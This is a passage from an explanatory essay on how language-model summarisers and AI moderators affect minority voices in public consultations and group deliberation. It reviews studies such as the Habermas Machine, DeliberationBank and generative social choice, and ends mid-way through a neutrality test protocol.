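A minority group can contain a smaller minority with different needs. One of the ten disabled residents is blind. She needs a lift to the shops and approves of c1, but quiet electric cars on a street without kerbs would put her in danger. A delegate for the group might never mention this. Mansbridge warns against assuming that all members of a group share one outlook, and observes that feminist organisations often described women's concerns in terms that suited white middle-class women. In a later essay, *Contingent yes revisited*, she gives an example of enclave deliberation by Black women in the US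 Congress. They formed their own groups, including one on Black maternal health.

Groups could be divided further until everyone had a separate seat. It is reasonable to stop when a subgroup wants the same thing from the decision as the rest of its group. The blind resident wants something different, a marked lane that keeps cars away from people on foot. As one person in a hundred, she can't claim a tenth of the slate, but she can ask where the cars will drive and expect an answer before the council votes.

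## When an AI merges many voices into one text

The council will hear the blind resident's question about where cars will drive only if somebody passes it on. In a large consultation, a language model often does this job by reading every comment and writing a page or two for the people who decide. The summary has room for only some points, so writing it, like filling a slate, means choosing what to include. But a slate consists of comments that people wrote, in an order that anyone can check against the votes. A summary has no such ranking, so a reader can't see that c1, the comment about car access, came sixteenth.

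Suppose the council gets a single paragraph about the street. The model might leave c1 out. It might soften it to "some participants mentioned access", which drops the demand. Or it might write "some participants want to keep cars on the street", which keeps the demand but drops the reason, so ten people who can't walk to the chemist sound like drivers who prefer not to walk. Both sentences are accurate, and a councillor who hasn't read the comments can't tell what they leave out.

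*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. Readers expect a summary to be coherent. When the sources contradict each other, a model can make the summary coherent by averaging out the disagreement, and the majority's view tends to dominate the result.

The AI may also produce a merged sentence that no participant wrote. The approval matrix has no column for that sentence, so someone has to ask the participants what they think of it or predict their answers, and the best-known experiment did both.

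### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind that writes a statement for a group and revises it in response to the group's objections. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. The participants were UK adults, usually in groups of five, who never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

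1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes a number of candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, using that person's written opinion.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election.
5. Participants rank a few of the resulting statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
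6. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write new candidates, and repeats steps 3 to 5.
7. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs, so near-copies don't take votes from each other. If the software counted only first choices, three people who wanted permits for disabled drivers might split two to one between two wordings of the same idea, and the more popular wording would only tie with the two people who wanted no cars. But the Schulze method gives minorities no special protection. If three of the five rank a statement first, it wins however much the others dislike it. How well the winning statement reflects the minority's views depends on which candidates the model writes and what the critiques change.

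To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about a fifth longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system beats a skilled mediator. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view.

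Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. To test whether they simply liked the version they had worked on, the researchers ran a further experiment in which one version of the system didn't receive the critiques. Revisions that used the critiques still ranked higher. Opinions within groups also moved closer together. The larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, but didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions.

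Tessler and colleagues also measured whose views the statements reflected. Software converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". If the majority's average opinion is at 1 and the minority's is at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The first statements gave minorities that weight on average, which matched their average share of the group, 29%. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, above the minority's share. The researchers think this happened because the first statement appealed to the majority, which left the minority with more to criticise.

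This measure captures only how far a text leans for or against something. A statement could give the ten disabled residents their full weight by supporting the street closure slightly less strongly, without ever mentioning that some people can't walk far. The extra weight also didn't mean that minorities gained ground. The side that began as the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

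### What its designers and critics think now

Those experiments used Chinchilla, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed. An online assembly of 200 representative UK residents tested the system in spring 2023. Several of the same researchers reassess the idea in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* and identify three places where such a system can be unfair.

One influence on the final text is the voting rule, which a convener can at least read and change. Another is the prediction of each person's ranking, which may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The third is the list of candidate statements. The original system removed exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the candidates diverse, so even a fair election might not include any statement that a minority wanted.

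They also doubt that success with five people would carry over to a thousand. A system that seeks endorsement from a very large group might write something short and bland, and no human could easily check whether it had invented some of the opinions. They suggest merging in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table, merge those statements in clusters of ten, and then merge the results into one text. People could inspect the text at every stage.

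Merging in stages can also erase a minority's views. Suppose 100 of the thousand residents are disabled and the software spreads them evenly, so that each table has one. If every table drops views held by only one person, a view shared by all 100 would disappear in the first round. The convener could let some people with the same concern share a table, or carry every table's dissent forward separately. Nobody has yet shown that merging in stages works in a real consultation.

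Merging also does little to ease the shortage of participants' attention. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save the mediator's time, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

Others object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus is a precondition of good discussion rather than its target. The designers reply that common ground need not mean agreement on a policy. The system could state where a group agrees and where it disagrees, which would give the next meeting an agenda. That would suit the shopping street better than a single statement that everyone can live with.

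In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) questions whether language models can combine conflicting perspectives at all. Across 1,980 discussions in groups of five, AI agents were about as respectful and as ready to give reasons as people are, but they improved little on the Deliberative Reason Index. To calculate this index, researchers ask participants to rate a set of arguments and rank some policies, then check whether each pair of participants agrees about the policies as much as they agree about the arguments. A group can score well while disagreeing, as long as its members disagree for reasons they all recognise.

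This is only indirect evidence about the Habermas Machine, because people supply the opinions that its AI merges. Flechtner's distinction still matters when evaluating it, since two people can endorse the same statement for unrelated reasons, and an evaluator who relies on approval ratings would count that as a success.

### Whose opinions a summary misses

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested summaries on a larger scale. For their DeliberationBank dataset, they asked 3,000 Americans for a written opinion on one of ten questions, on topics such as tipping, refugees or tariffs. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then judged a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The researchers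 trained a small model on these judgements and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

The best and worst of the 18 differed by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved as the models read more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minority opinions, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and defined minority opinions in two ways. Under the first definition, an opinion is a minority one if its author thinks it differs from most Americans' opinions. Under the second, software measures how unusual each comment's content is compared with others on the same side or topic, and the most unusual tenth count as minority opinions. The table shows how much worse the summaries represented minority opinions than the rest.

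| Definition of a minority opinion | Tariffs | How AI has changed your life |
|---|---|---|
| The author thinks most people disagree | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| The content is unusual | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

The two definitions picked out almost entirely different people. When the researchers applied the second one to all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen opinions, and every model showed it. The bias is therefore real but small on average, about 0.3 of a point on the human judges' five-point scale. The scoring model's scores also correlate only moderately with people's (about 0.48).

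The same average gap could arise if a summary represented every unusual opinion slightly worse, or if it covered most of them well and left a few out completely, and that difference matters most here. Some unusual opinions are no great loss. For example, one comment that the software flagged was about using AI to help ferment kombucha. Neither definition identifies people with a lot at stake, so a convener who worries about c1 has to check for it.

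A summary would also be unfair if the model gave more weight to comments near the top of its input. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites DeliberationBank as evidence that models do this. The latest version of the DeliberationBank paper doesn't support the claim, although its list of contributions still mentions order bias. In a test reported in an appendix, Zhu and colleagues had two models summarize lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent relationship between a comment's position and how well the summary represented it. Other models may behave differently, but a convener can easily check by shuffling the comments a few times and seeing whether any point disappears from the summary.

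### Writing a slate with a guarantee

A divided group may be better served by several statements than by one. *Generative Social Choice* sets out a way to write them under balanced JR, so that each statement stands for an equal share of the participants. It gives the language model two jobs. The model predicts how a participant would rate any statement, and it writes statements that a given number of people would rate highly. For five statements and 100 people, the method works like this:

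1. Look for the statement that makes the 20th-highest rating as high as possible, so that at least 20 people like it.
2. Put it on the slate, and set aside the 20 people who like it best.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, and so on.

Merging comments can help a group whose members word their comments differently, such as ten disabled residents split between wanting parking by the door and wanting a shuttle bus. The model could write "people who cannot walk far must be able to reach the shops", and all ten might approve of it. But that statement leaves out the choice between parking and a bus, so it shouldn't replace the two original comments in the record.

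The guarantee holds against every statement anyone could write, not just those already submitted, but only if the model does both jobs perfectly. In the experiment, GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. It was also poor at identifying which people could agree, so the researchers formed the groups with clustering software and used the model only to write the groups' statements.

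In the abortion trial, a separate group of 100 Americans rated the five statements, which had been written from other people's opinions. The researchers matched each statement to 20 of the raters, and 84 of the 100 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one chose a rating below "well". A simpler approach, in which GPT-4o read all the opinions and wrote five statements in one go, did almost as well. With that approach, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings and three chose one below "well". The more elaborate method is probably worth using mainly where a convener needs to show that no sizeable group has lost its share.

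Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, worked out what happens to the guarantee when the model makes mistakes. They describe the mistakes with four numbers:

- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- δ is how many rating levels a written statement may fall short of the level requested.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that the statement wins.
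- μ is the share of the allowed length that the model effectively uses.

Their method then protects only groups at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size, and only from losses of more than 2β + δ rating levels. Suppose the model's predictions can be wrong by one level and it finds statements with 80% of the possible supporters, but it makes no other mistakes. A group must then be at least 1.25 times the usual size, and it isn't protected from losses of up to two levels. On a slate of ten for the street, a protected group would need 13 people, so the ten disabled residents would lose their guarantee because of the model's mistakes alone.

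The three researchers also made a change that is easier to apply. They limited the number of words in the slate instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two sentences of equal length make the group look evenly split. Under the new rule, the nine get 90% of the words.

They tested this on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green. To look for neglected groups, they checked whether some alternative statement would have served enough people better. Between 5% and 19% of the alternatives exposed such a group, compared with 13% to 65% when GPT-4o wrote the whole slate from one prompt. A language model estimated the ratings, so these results still need testing with participants.

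### Merging beliefs before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues separate deciding what a summary should contain from writing it. They worked with film reviews, which often conflict. A language model first reduces each review to simple verdicts on seven aspects, such as "plot: good" or "pacing: bad". A formula then finds the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the reviews overall. Finally, a language model turns that set into prose.

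This helped weak models a lot. When a small Llama model merged the reviews while writing, its summaries scored 1.2 out of 10 for showing where critics disagreed. With the formula, they scored 6.4. GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.1. Another language model gave these scores, but the researchers saw similar differences when they read summaries of 50 films themselves. A convener with a strong model may therefore gain little in quality, but would still have a merging rule that people can inspect.

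A formula that minimizes total disagreement can remove a minority view before the writing starts. Suppose 18 people want to keep car access and 82 don't. Siding with the 82 leaves 18 people in disagreement, while siding with the 18 leaves 82, so the formula picks the majority's position. For a consultation, it would be better to pass on the 18 to 82 split.

Reducing comments to verdicts also removes the reasons behind them, and a fixed list of aspects has no place for a point nobody expected. Seven aspects may be enough for a film, but a town that listed trade, noise, safety and parking might have nowhere to record that someone can't walk to the chemist.

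### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most useful safeguard is probably a link from every sentence to the comments behind it. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built something close to this for a European Commission consultation on consumer protection online. Their software processed 4,322 submissions and attached at least one exact quotation to every topic it found. It produced 20,951 quotations, and 99.1% matched the originals when checked. It also found concerns that weren't on the Commission's list, including age verification and censorship by payment companies.

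A matching quotation proves that someone wrote those words, but not that the software interpreted them correctly, and it can't reveal a point the software missed. About 140 submissions in the project's dashboard have no topic attached. A facilitator should publish a similar list for a summary, with every comment that no sentence in the summary links to, and have a person read it. The list would include c1 if the summary had dropped it.

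A count beside each claim shows readers whether "some participants" means two people or two thousand. Bertaglia and colleagues show the number of submissions next to each topic. But language models are unreliable at counting opinions. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that they tend to mistake different wordings for different opinions. In one of its examples, eight passages in a paragraph expressed only four opinions. Ordinary software should therefore do the counting, using votes or the linked comments. It should count people rather than comments, since 12 supporters of blue benches can write 300 comments. The summary should also distinguish between people who raised a point themselves and people who approved of it when asked, because a hundred people may agree with something that only three thought to mention.

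Giving the model the counts before it writes may also improve the text. *REFER* (2025) does this, then has the model compare its draft with the counts and revise it. According to Aghaebe and colleagues, this approach can improve larger models' coverage of minority opinions but works less consistently with smaller models.

The evidence for a separate record of dissent is thinner. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a system that treats dissent as useful information and presents people's different experiences, linked to the source interviews, instead of a single outcome. The Habermas Machine's results also suggest that minorities have more influence on a text when they can object to a draft. Neither source shows that a separate record changes what a decision-maker does, but keeping one takes little effort and preserves what merging tends to lose. The facilitator should write the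 record from the original comments, because dissent is hard to recover once a summary has softened it. The record should give the reasons in the dissenters' own words and shouldn't need the majority's approval.

Letting participants correct the text has the best experimental support, since people preferred the Habermas Machine's statements after it revised them in response to critiques. That evidence comes from groups of about five people who were still taking part. Reboot Democracy also recommends letting the people a summary represents contest it, but thousands of people won't check a long report for mistakes, and many will have left by the time it appears.

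Links make the task much smaller because the software can send each person only the sentence that cites their comment and ask whether it is right. If the sentence says that the ten disabled residents "want to keep cars on the street" but leaves out why, they can add the reason in a minute. When a commenter and the facilitator can't agree on the wording, the report can print the original comment beside the sentence. The right to correct the text should cover only a person's own view, because otherwise the 55 residents could remove c1 from the report.

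## AI moderators in live discussion

Participants correct a report after the discussion has ended, but a moderator (a facilitator that works live) can act while people are still talking and may still change their minds. Suppose ten people from the shopping street meet online: six residents, three traders and one disabled resident. The disabled resident mentions that some people can't walk to the chemist, but nobody responds and the others go back to talking about benches. An AI moderator could do five things for a concern like hers.

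| Intervention | What the moderator does | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Share out speaking time | Runs a queue and limits each turn | With equal time per person, the six residents still get six times as much as she does |
| Invite a quiet member | Asks her if she wants to add anything | She may have preferred to stay silent |
| Restate a point | Repeats her remark and asks the others to respond | Repetition can make any proposal look more popular than it is |
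| Voice a missing argument | Raises car access itself if nobody else has | The others may ignore it because it comes from software |
| Relay a private message | Rewords something she sent privately and posts it as its own | She gets no credit and can't easily defend the point |

An AI moderator could help members of a minority speak more, get more attention for what they say, or have more influence on what the group thinks and decides. Software can measure speech by counting words. To measure attention, researchers have to check whether anyone took up a point or ask people whether they felt heard. To measure influence, they have to compare opinions or decisions.

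### Who talks most, and whether it matters

Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, analysed 9,810 speeches by 664 young Americans. They met online in groups of about ten over a weekend in May 2021 to discuss electoral reform, climate policy and economic inequality. Men spoke 34% longer than other participants on the first day and 54% longer on the second, after allowing for race and education. White participants spoke 22% longer than others on the first day and 27% longer on the second. People who already had a degree spoke 30% and 54% longer on those days than those still studying for their first. On the first day, 61 of 589 people never spoke, and people with less education were more likely to stay silent.

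These gaps appeared even though the platform, developed at Stanford, had an automated moderator. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a queue that everyone can see, turns of up to 45 seconds, and a group vote to move to the next topic. The moderator doesn't limit how often someone speaks, so a person who joins the queue twice as often can get twice as much time. Giving priority to whoever has spoken least would correct that. The software wouldn't need to know anyone's race or gender, which would be a poor guide anyway, because Kim's model explained less than a tenth of the variation in speaking time.

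People who talked longer did not clearly have more influence. Kim checked whether each group's average opinion moved towards the views its more advantaged members had held beforehand. Depending on how advantage was defined, this happened in 48% to 58% of cases, which is close to chance. *Deliberative Distortions?* likewise found that socially advantaged people did not routinely dominate in 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 Deliberative Polls, which combine small-group discussion with surveys before and after.

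This is good evidence against the claim that advantaged people usually get their way in such events. But the events are carefully structured, and no participant is another's boss. Group averages also can't show whether one person with an unusual problem was heard.

Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from the 2021 discussions and looked for what did predict changes of opinion. Groups that expressed more support for a proposal tended to move further towards it. This also held, more weakly, for members who hadn't spoken on that topic. The link between support and movement was stronger in groups that gave better reasons, but not in groups that raised more new points. The study is observational, so the reasons may not have caused the movement. If they did, the moderator would help the disabled resident more by asking why she needs a car than by giving her another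 turn.

### Agreement, inclusion and money

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 879 people in groups of three. In each of three rounds, a group had five minutes to discuss by text how to divide a donation among three charities. Members stated their preferred split privately before and after. The researchers donated $7,200 based on the answers, and groups that agreed more closely had more say in where it went.

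The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three AI models as moderators. The second, with 675 people, compared three ways of running a discussion:

- no moderator
- a moderator that mainly summarised
- a moderator that looked for problems, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions about them

AI moderation did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. After the first round of discussion, the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement.

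Participants nevertheless preferred having a moderator, and nearly 200 of their comments credited it with including people. But it did not make participation more equal. Groups wrote about 14 messages with either moderator and 15 without one, and the differences between members stayed about the same. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too harsh, since people can feel more included when someone acknowledges their point, even if they write no more. Participation was also already fairly equal without a moderator. Members wrote about five messages each, with a typical spread within a group of only about one and a half messages.

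The moderators did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning moderator than with no moderator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. From the transcripts, the moderators appear to have repeated participants' proposed splits, which turned some unusual proposals into reference points. If one person suggests giving a charity almost nothing and the moderator restates this as an option, the others may start bargaining from there.

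Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. With nine charities and two moderators, a few differences could arise by chance, but this one was probably too large to be due to chance. The result is a reason for caution about restating points for a minority, because repetition that could draw attention to a neglected concern could also promote whatever proposal the moderator happens to repeat.

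### Learning when to stay quiet

Parisi and colleagues' participants often complained about interruptions. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, published in October, tried to learn better timing from recorded discussions. Their method works as follows:

1. Groups of three discuss a policy, negotiate over money and choose a charity. AI moderators follow instructions that the researchers wrote for each task.
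2. A language model reads the transcripts, the participants' ratings and the results, and turns what it finds into general rules for moderators.
3. Another model compares what a moderator would do under the new rules and under the previous version, without knowing which is which.
4. The software keeps rules that seem to help, revises or removes others, and repeats the process.

This produced 53 human-readable rules. Many are instructions to wait, for example while messages are coming quickly or after one participant has asked another a question. Others favour inviting quieter members individually and asking one person one question at a time. The rules also favour questions over suggested numbers, which could anchor the group's decision. This precaution is sensible given the charity experiments.

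Liu and colleagues compared 432 conversations under the original instructions with 462 under the learned rules. The new moderator wrote about 25% fewer messages. Average ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and comfort with speaking rose slightly, from 4.63 to 4.69. Participants did not feel significantly more heard, and they wrote about as many messages as before.

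The comparison wasn't randomised. Different people took part in the two sets of conversations, and those in the second set expected less from an AI moderator to begin with. Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings under the learned rules, which Liu and colleagues suggest could indicate fairer treatment. Some of that similarity may arise only because ratings near the end of a scale have less room to differ. The safest conclusion is that a moderator can say less without making the experience noticeably worse.

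Invitations can also seem unfair. Under the original instructions, one participant complained that the moderator followed up with only one or two people. A moderator that invites the disabled resident to speak should also invite others who have said little, and let anyone decline.

### Raising an argument nobody has made

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes ArgumentBot, which looks for missing arguments instead of quiet people. The researchers surveyed 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society and compiled a list of arguments about using AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes of a ten-minute chat, a language model compared the conversation with the list. The bot then picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

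Two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, tested the bot in groups of four or five. In the first, groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 without it. In the second, the average was 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on how the researchers presented it. Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference.

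The extra arguments may not have been the participants' own ideas, because the bot supplied three arguments in each discussion and the count included those that people took up in reply. This is still progress for a neglected concern, since people have to notice an argument to reply to it. But the results concern what people said, and someone can discuss an argument without giving it any weight in their decision.

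The bot widened the range of arguments, but it did not make participation more balanced or make people feel better represented. In the second experiment, people with the bot felt they had less opportunity to contribute, and in three of its four versions they rated the discussion as less representative. The researchers had expected the opposite. The bot may have taken up room in a short chat, or its questions may have reminded people how much they had left out.

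### Helping an outnumbered junior

Participants in these experiments had little reason to fear one another. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which one member had reason to fear the others. They randomly assigned 96 Koreans to roles in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups had to choose a team leader to promote and a contractor to hire. Instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer the safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus, and the junior knew this.

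Each group made two decisions, one without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted a gentle counterargument to the majority after every eight messages. In the other half, it also accepted private messages from the junior, which it reworded and posted as its own. Mixing the two kinds of message was meant to hide the junior's identity, and even that a person disagreed. The seniors didn't know about the private channel.

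The table shows the juniors' averages. Ratings run from 1 to 7, and a high score for feeling marginalised is bad.

| Measure | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

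The AI's counterarguments made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied, but not safer. One junior said the AI's disagreement made them feel less alone.

When the AI relayed messages, juniors felt less safe, more marginalised and less influential than without AI. A senior explained part of the reason: "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors typed about 23% more with the AI but did not send more messages, and the increase in typing was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

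Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, argue that presenting a junior member's idea as the AI's protected the junior but took away their ownership of the idea and gave it less weight. If the seniors dismiss the message, the junior sees their idea rejected and can't defend it as their own without giving up anonymity. The delay made this worse, because the idea had to wait for the AI's next turn, and the conversation could have moved on by then.

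About 80% of the final decisions followed the seniors' preference, and there is no sign that the relay gave juniors more influence. Even the counterarguments, which juniors liked, didn't noticeably help them get their way. The relay may have produced more speech, but juniors felt they received less attention.

Only 12 juniors tried each kind of AI, and they were playing a role for an afternoon, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The risk is still plausible enough that a facilitator shouldn't offer a relay as a safe way to disagree with a manager. Labelling a relayed message as coming from a participant might make people take it more seriously, but in a group with one obvious dissenter it would reveal who wrote it. The label would work better in a meeting of 200, where many people could have sent the message.

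### Helping people prepare

An AI can also help before the discussion starts and then leave people to talk. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, each participant spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone in a group did the same activity.

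A language model then rated the discussions for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement. The chatbot mainly helped groups whose members disagreed beforehand.

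The same language model served as both chatbot and judge, so it might have favoured discussions that resembled its own reasoning. This is less worrying because Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and a sample of human ratings.

Two other results matter for quieter people. The chatbot seemed to improve contributions across the whole range of participants, whereas writing alone mainly helped those who were already contributing well. Chatbot users also reported understanding their opponents' reasons better just before the discussion, though this advantage faded by the end. A resident who has spent a few minutes imagining why someone would oppose the closure may pay more attention when the disabled resident speaks.

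The chatbot did not change how far people's opinions moved. On a seven-point scale, the average movement was 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with writing and 0.79 with the video. In the chatbot groups, more of the movement came before the discussion. Li and colleagues take the similar averages as a sign that the chatbot didn't steer people. This is reassuring, though people could have moved similar amounts in different directions. The study found no difference in average direction either. It didn't test whether minorities persuaded anyone, so preparation is best seen as a way to improve attention.

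### Speaking for people who are absent

None of this helps people who aren't in the meeting, such as residents of the suburb that would receive the street's diverted traffic. An AI could speak for them, using an approach tested in the Netherlands by Xia, Wang and colleagues in *Consensus or Diversity?*. They started with a climate survey of more than 12,000 people. Software grouped similar answers, and a language model wrote a persona for each group. During a discussion, the AI chose a persona whose view was missing, showed a card describing it and argued from its point of view, using evidence from a prepared collection of documents.

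Sixteen master's students in four groups discussed compulsory energy improvements for homes and more wind farms in the North Sea, using this AI and another that summarised common ground. Most groups' average opinions became more moderate with the personas, whereas with the common-ground AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The students found the personas more useful for understanding other views, but no better at increasing respect or empathy. Four groups are far too few to establish an effect, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. Every group also used an AI, so we can't tell how opinions would have moved without one.

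The case for letting an AI speak is strongest when an affected group's views would otherwise go unheard. No meeting has room for everyone a decision affects, and like-minded people who talk only to one another can become more extreme. If no one from an affected suburb is present, an AI can explain the residents' likely objection in a minute, without getting a vote. Even a rough account of their interests may be better than none.

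But nobody in the suburb chose this representative, and they can't correct it if it gets their view wrong. They might accept the traffic in return for a safe crossing outside the school, but an old survey wouldn't show that, and a persona built from it can't agree to the trade on their behalf. A typical profile also leaves out unusual members of a group, such as the blind resident among the disabled residents. Xia and colleagues warn that a language model may be biased in how it chooses and plays the personas. A convener could also use a convincing persona as an excuse not to invite real people.

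These objections apply far more to imitating a person than to raising an argument. A moderator can ask where the diverted traffic will go without posing as someone who lives there. ArgumentBot works this way, although experts supplied its arguments and may have missed what patients would say. The absent people's own writing is a better source. The moderator can quote a suburban resident's comment, say where it came from and ask the group to respond.

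Personas are easier to justify for people who can't be invited, such as a street's residents thirty years from now, as long as the moderator presents the personas as guesses.

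## What neutrality means and how to test it

A moderator that raises a missing argument or invites a quiet person to speak changes the discussion on purpose. Anyone who dislikes the result can fairly ask whether the moderator was neutral, and they could mean any of three things:

- **Procedural neutrality:** the facilitator treats contributions by the same rule, whoever makes them and whichever side they support.
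- **Neutrality of effect:** the group's result ends up where it would have been without the facilitator's own leaning.
- **Perceived neutrality:** participants believe the facilitator treated them fairly.

A neutral procedure can conflict with a neutral effect. Suppose the facilitator on the shopping street removes all names and fills a slate of five by upvoting. Every approval counts once, so the procedure is neutral, but c1, the comment about car access, still comes last. Suppose the residents would have added permits for disabled drivers if they had heard c1. Instead, the town closes the street completely because the rule favours the largest group's comments, so the effect isn't neutral. A facilitator who reserved a place for c1 would correct the result by treating one comment specially, and many of the 55 residents would see that as favouritism.

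The conflict isn't inevitable. GreedyCC, the proportional procedure, gives c1 a place on a slate of ten while treating everyone alike.

Perceived neutrality is a poor guide to the other two kinds of neutrality. Parisi and colleagues found that participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where AI moderators shifted money between charities.

### Two axioms and what they leave out

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has a precise version of procedural neutrality. It consists of two axioms:

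- **Anonymity:** if two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if two options exchange all their votes, they also exchange places in the result.

In an approval matrix, this means reordering the rows or columns must not affect which comments win. Upvoting and GreedyCC both satisfy the two axioms, apart from ties, but they choose different slates given the same votes, so satisfying the axioms doesn't show which method is fairer.

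Bridging between named groups violates the anonymity axiom because the result depends on whether an approval comes from a resident or a trader. Quotas in a lottery violate it for the same reason. A convener may have good reasons for violating the axiom, but should state them.

Ties are a problem for neutrality. The residents' ten comments have identical support, so a rule that must pick five can treat them equally only by drawing lots. Putting the oldest first favours whoever wrote early.

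Both axioms apply only to the finished matrix, so they don't cover whom the convener invited, who wrote the opening statements, how many people saw each comment or how the summary describes the winners. They also don't take into account what the comments are about. If comments on car access and blue benches had the same pattern of votes, an anonymous and neutral rule would have to treat them alike.

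### Can any rule be neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be fully neutral about politics:

1. Every answer to a political question takes some position. The midpoint between left and right is itself a moderate position.
2. Doing nothing also favours someone, usually the stronger side.
3. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it already ranks some views above others.
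4. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.
5. Language models learn from biased data. Their answers also vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular case.

The second point applies to facilitators, since a chair who never intervenes lets the most confident speakers dominate. The fourth is weaker for a facilitator than for a chatbot, because researchers can estimate a facilitator's average effect by giving some groups no facilitator, and people can check a published rule without knowing why anyone chose it.

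Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try to approximate neutrality. They cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to get closer to it. One is to give much the same answer whoever is asking. Another is to present every reasonable view, though this can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one.

Selection can also be impartial in the way a judge's ruling can. A judge has to decide for one side, but can apply the same standards to both, give reasons and allow an appeal. A convener can choose a rule before seeing whom it benefits, apply it to everyone and let people challenge the result. The choice between upvoting and proportional selection still depends on values, and the convener should defend it by explaining those values.

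### A test protocol

A tester can change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the facilitator's output changes. The tester needs a saved copy of a real or realistic consultation, and can work through these steps:

1. Run the facilitator about 20 times on the same input to see how much its output varies by itself.
2. Swap the labels that show who wrote each comment or which side they support.
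3. Shuffle the order of the comments.
4. Reword one view in different dialects and styles.
5. Compare exposure and representation across groups.
6. Compare the decisions of groups that had the facilitator with those of groups that had none.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
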